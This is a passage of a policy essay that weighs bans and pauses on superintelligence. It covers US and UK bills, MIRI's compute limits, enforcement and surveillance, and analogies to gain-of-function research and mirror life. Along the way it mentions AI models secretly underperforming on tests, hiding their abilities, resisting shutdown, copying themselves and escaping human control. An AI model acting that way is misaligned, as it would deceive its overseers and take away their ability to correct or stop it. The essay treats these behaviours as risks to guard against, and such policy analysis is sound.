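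That is a fair criticism of the current proposal, but the essay contains one idea that could constrain OpenAI. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If strict, such a threshold might have blocked the release of GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

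A bill in the US Congress comes closest to an absolute ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would "permanently prohibit" superintelligence and that it has little chance of passing. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no condition for lifting the ban. People who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years. A separate pause on other advanced AI would end once a new federal agency had safety rules in place. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but developers could not gain an exemption by offering better safeguards or larger benefits.

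More than 70 members of both houses of the UK Parliament asked the prime minister to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

### Why ban development as well as release

The opening section's case for building first assumes that the developer can withhold a dangerous model. That might not be possible with a superintelligence. If no laboratory could contain it, building it would amount to releasing it blind. In the invented example, the value of building would then fall from about +3 to about −17 (−16 for a blind release and about −1 for the risk of development). If the system permanently took control from people, they could not use what they had learned to do better next time.

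Defenders of development can reply that AI improves in steps, so smaller failures will come first and developers can stop when those occur. The Hugging Face breach was one such failure, and it led OpenAI to improve its monitoring. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They also think AI that automates AI research might produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. Early failures would then help only if developers had time to respond and the later danger resembled the earlier one.

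Tests may not reveal the danger either. OpenAI already doubted that it could reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming, and a superintelligence might be much better at hiding its abilities. But researchers need capable models to develop better tests, so a ban on building them would slow this work.

Scher and colleagues doubt that AI itself will solve the alignment problem and make a long halt unnecessary, as some researchers hope. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones are more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need either a system that was already aligned or a way to get useful work from one that wasn't. These difficulties are a reason not to rely on the plan when a mistake could be permanent, though they don't show that it would fail.

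A finished system also creates pressure to use it. The developer has already spent the money, and patients or customers can point to a specific model that could help them. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview for only about two months before releasing a model of the same class, and OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning. Both companies added safeguards first, so these cases don't prove that they gave in to pressure. The cases show that companies can withhold a model for a time, but not that a company could withhold a very valuable one for decades.

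Scher and colleagues add a practical reason to act before training. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models, which would require more invasive inspections. Someone who worries about government surveillance might therefore prefer a ban on training to a later ban on use.

A clear ban is also harder to argue away than a weighing of benefits and risks. In the invented example, a release with a benefit of 10 and a 5% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected harm of 50, so the developer should stop. If the developer underestimates the risk at 0.5%, the expected harm appears to be only 5 and the release looks worthwhile. Under a ban, such an estimate can't change the decision. A company can still abandon a clear rule, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise, but Anthropic had to do so openly. People can also still argue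 about whether a ban covers a particular system.

### Where to draw the line

The *Statement on Superintelligence* covers only systems that outperform everyone at almost everything. A developer could train such a system while claiming to expect something weaker, and the ban would clearly apply only once it was too late. Sanders and Casar use a much lower threshold, covering AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A court might find that some existing models already meet it. In November 2026, an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

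The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. Depending on the exact wording, the ban might apply to existing products such as Muse Spark, which Meta rated High for chemical and biological risk before adding safeguards.

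MIRI's agreement instead bases its limit on computing power, which inspectors can measure before training begins. This makes the limit clearer, but it also forbids many systems that are far from superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times MIRI's limit. The American laws on frontier models apply starting at 10²⁶ operations.

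A limit on computing power also weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, in five years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. This is their main reason for proposing to ban some research as well, although they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

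Supporters of a ban can reply that many good laws use a rough measure and forbid some harmless acts, as speed limits do when they apply to careful drivers. This is a reasonable defence if the chance of extinction is substantial and the limit on AI development leaves most of AI's benefits intact.

### The benefits a ban would give up

Even supporters of a halt accept that superintelligence could be extremely valuable. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's Malo Bourgon said that if people could control it, it could bring abundance and flourishing on a scale that would otherwise be impossible. A temporary ban would only delay these benefits for humanity, but people who died in the meantime would never receive them. Bostrom bases his argument for faster development on this loss.

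Whether a halt saves lives on balance can depend on how long it lasts. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and about 62 million people die each year. If a halt removed the whole risk, but superintelligence would have prevented all ordinary deaths, the halt would lead to more deaths than it prevented after about 13 years. If superintelligence would have prevented only half of ordinary deaths, it would take about 26 years to reach that point. Both estimates count every death equally and ignore future generations.

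On these assumptions, a 10% risk alone would not justify a halt lasting many decades. But Yudkowsky and Soares believe the risk from present methods is far higher, and anyone who cares about future generations has another reason to wait. A halt would be harder to justify if it reduced the risk more slowly or only partly.

The organisers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* reply that people can have many of the benefits without superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* predicts that AI tools could help solve the world's most pressing problems. Casar also expects medical breakthroughs from AI and does not want to pause all of it. In an essay on interest.co.nz, Microsoft's AI chief proposes limiting superintelligence to particular fields and avoiding "at all costs" an unbounded system with total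 autonomy.

The best answer to the charge that a ban would sacrifice patients is probably that an AI can design medicines without surpassing people at everything else. But some discoveries may need a system that can work across many fields. MIRI's proposed limits would also stop new general models well below superintelligence, so more benefits would be lost than under a ban on superintelligence alone.

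### Secret projects and sudden jumps

A ban in one country might only change who builds superintelligence first, so the argument from competitors applies to countries as well as companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcement elsewhere, the halt might last a couple of years. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Sanders–Casar bill would require the government to seek such an agreement but not to wait for one before pausing.

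Other critics doubt that any ban could work. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the *Statement on Superintelligence* futile and potentially dangerous. MIRI responds that frontier AI is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could trace chips through their supply chain, monitor electricity use and reward whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, so governments could also interview many of them.

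The allowance for small groups of chips shows how such monitoring could work. Sixteen chips that each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But if algorithms became three times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about eight months, so monitoring would become less reliable if forbidden research continued in secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between accepting the risk of a covert project and ending the agreement so that they can build superintelligence themselves.

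The end of a ban could also bring a sudden jump in capability. If governments stopped large training runs for ten years while algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the first large run after the ban would be as effective as one using about 59,000 times as much computing power when the ban began. Society would face all at once changes it might otherwise have met gradually.

MIRI's proposed ban on research would make this jump smaller. A coalition that could enforce a halt for decades could also require developers to restart slowly. The danger is greater if the agreement collapses, since the chips would still exist and a country could quickly use them. Destroying the chips and the means of making them might delay a restart by a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

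### The power needed for enforcement

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) gives two reasons for building superintelligence despite its risks. The first is that it could lead to a much better world. The second is that stopping it would be difficult and risky, because that would require something like worldwide surveillance and might still fail. OpenAI's 2026 essay proposes shared limits but doesn't explain how anyone would enforce them.

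Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They would narrow that power, make its use more transparent and put it under the control of several countries. They also argue that continuing AI development without an agreement is more dangerous, because as few as one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, and they might have more power than any inspection agency.

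That comparison is strongest if superintelligence is near. If it were still decades away, people would live with the surveillance long before they faced the danger it was meant to prevent. A ban would also have to be enforced against countries that refuse to join. MIRI's plan starts with diplomacy and sanctions, but allows countries to escalate to other means of disrupting a forbidden project. If those means included sabotage or military force, enforcing the ban could start a war, and governments would have to weigh that risk when judging the ban.

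### A pause on research into dangerous viruses

Biologists have already faced a similar choice. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the most disputed experiments make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Such work can show which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, but the altered virus could escape from the laboratory. Since nobody intends to release it, a rule that applied only to release would not address the main danger.

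In October 2014, after several safety failures at federal laboratories, the American government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health stopped 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them. The pause covered only federally funded research, so private and foreign laboratories could continue.

The government then had Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, formally assess the benefits. The firm estimated the risks of accidents and studied whether each kind of experiment helped with vaccines, drugs or disease surveillance, and whether safer methods could provide the same benefits. Its report of more than 1,000 pages quantified the risks of accidents but described the benefits mostly in words. Meta later also had difficulty quantifying the benefits of AI.

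A federal advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small part of the research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead at all because their possible benefits would not justify their risks. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a review of the most dangerous projects before they could be funded. A project could pass only if its benefits justified its risks and no safer method could answer the question equally well.

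The pause was a conditional prohibition that gave way to weighing projects case by case. It supports the view that a pause can be temporary and that people other than the researchers can decide when work resumes. It also shows how definitions can weaken a rule. In 2016 NIH decided that a project on bat coronaviruses, partly carried out in Wuhan, fell outside the pause, and people argued about that decision for years. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials prepared a new policy.

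### The call not to create mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists proposed a stricter rule for mirror life. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and living things consistently use only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala and colleagues (2024) warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural predators might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

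The scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, judged that the likely benefits did not warrant this risk. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and mirror bacteria could produce them in quantity. But chemists can make many of these molecules without creating a living organism. The scientists therefore supported continued work on the molecules but said that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in biological safeguards.

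Even the rule against creating mirror life was not absolute. It allowed for reconsideration if compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, but no benefit could make up for the lack of that evidence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is similar in this respect, though it also has a condition about public support.

Several circumstances made such a strict rule plausible. Biologists could explain from established science how the harm would occur before anyone made the organism. They could also define the organism precisely, since a bacterium built from mirror molecules is easy to distinguish from an ordinary one. The scientists thought its creation was probably at least a decade away, so no company had a finished product to defend and no country appeared to be racing to build one. Most importantly, chemists could obtain most of the benefits more safely,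 so a ban would sacrifice little.

The argument from irreversibility also applies to AI, because a superintelligence that spread copies of itself might be as hard to recall as a mirror bacterium. But other circumstances are much less favourable to a ban. Experts disagree about how likely superintelligence is to escape control, its possible benefits are enormous, and companies and governments are already competing to build more capable systems. The case for a near-absolute ban on superintelligence therefore needs a stronger argument about risk than the case against mirror life did, and better evidence that safer AI can provide most of the benefits.

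A ban on a narrower kind of AI system would be closer to the case of mirror bacteria. Society might lose little by forbidding AI that is designed to copy itself onto other people's computers or resist being switched off. Developers could test for these abilities and build useful tools without them. But Anthropic produced a highly skilled hacking model through general improvements in coding and reasoning, whereas nobody is likely to make a mirror bacterium by accident while improving an ordinary one. To prevent AI systems from acquiring forbidden abilities unexpectedly, regulators would have to stop development well before systems reached that point, which would also rule out some useful and harmless systems.
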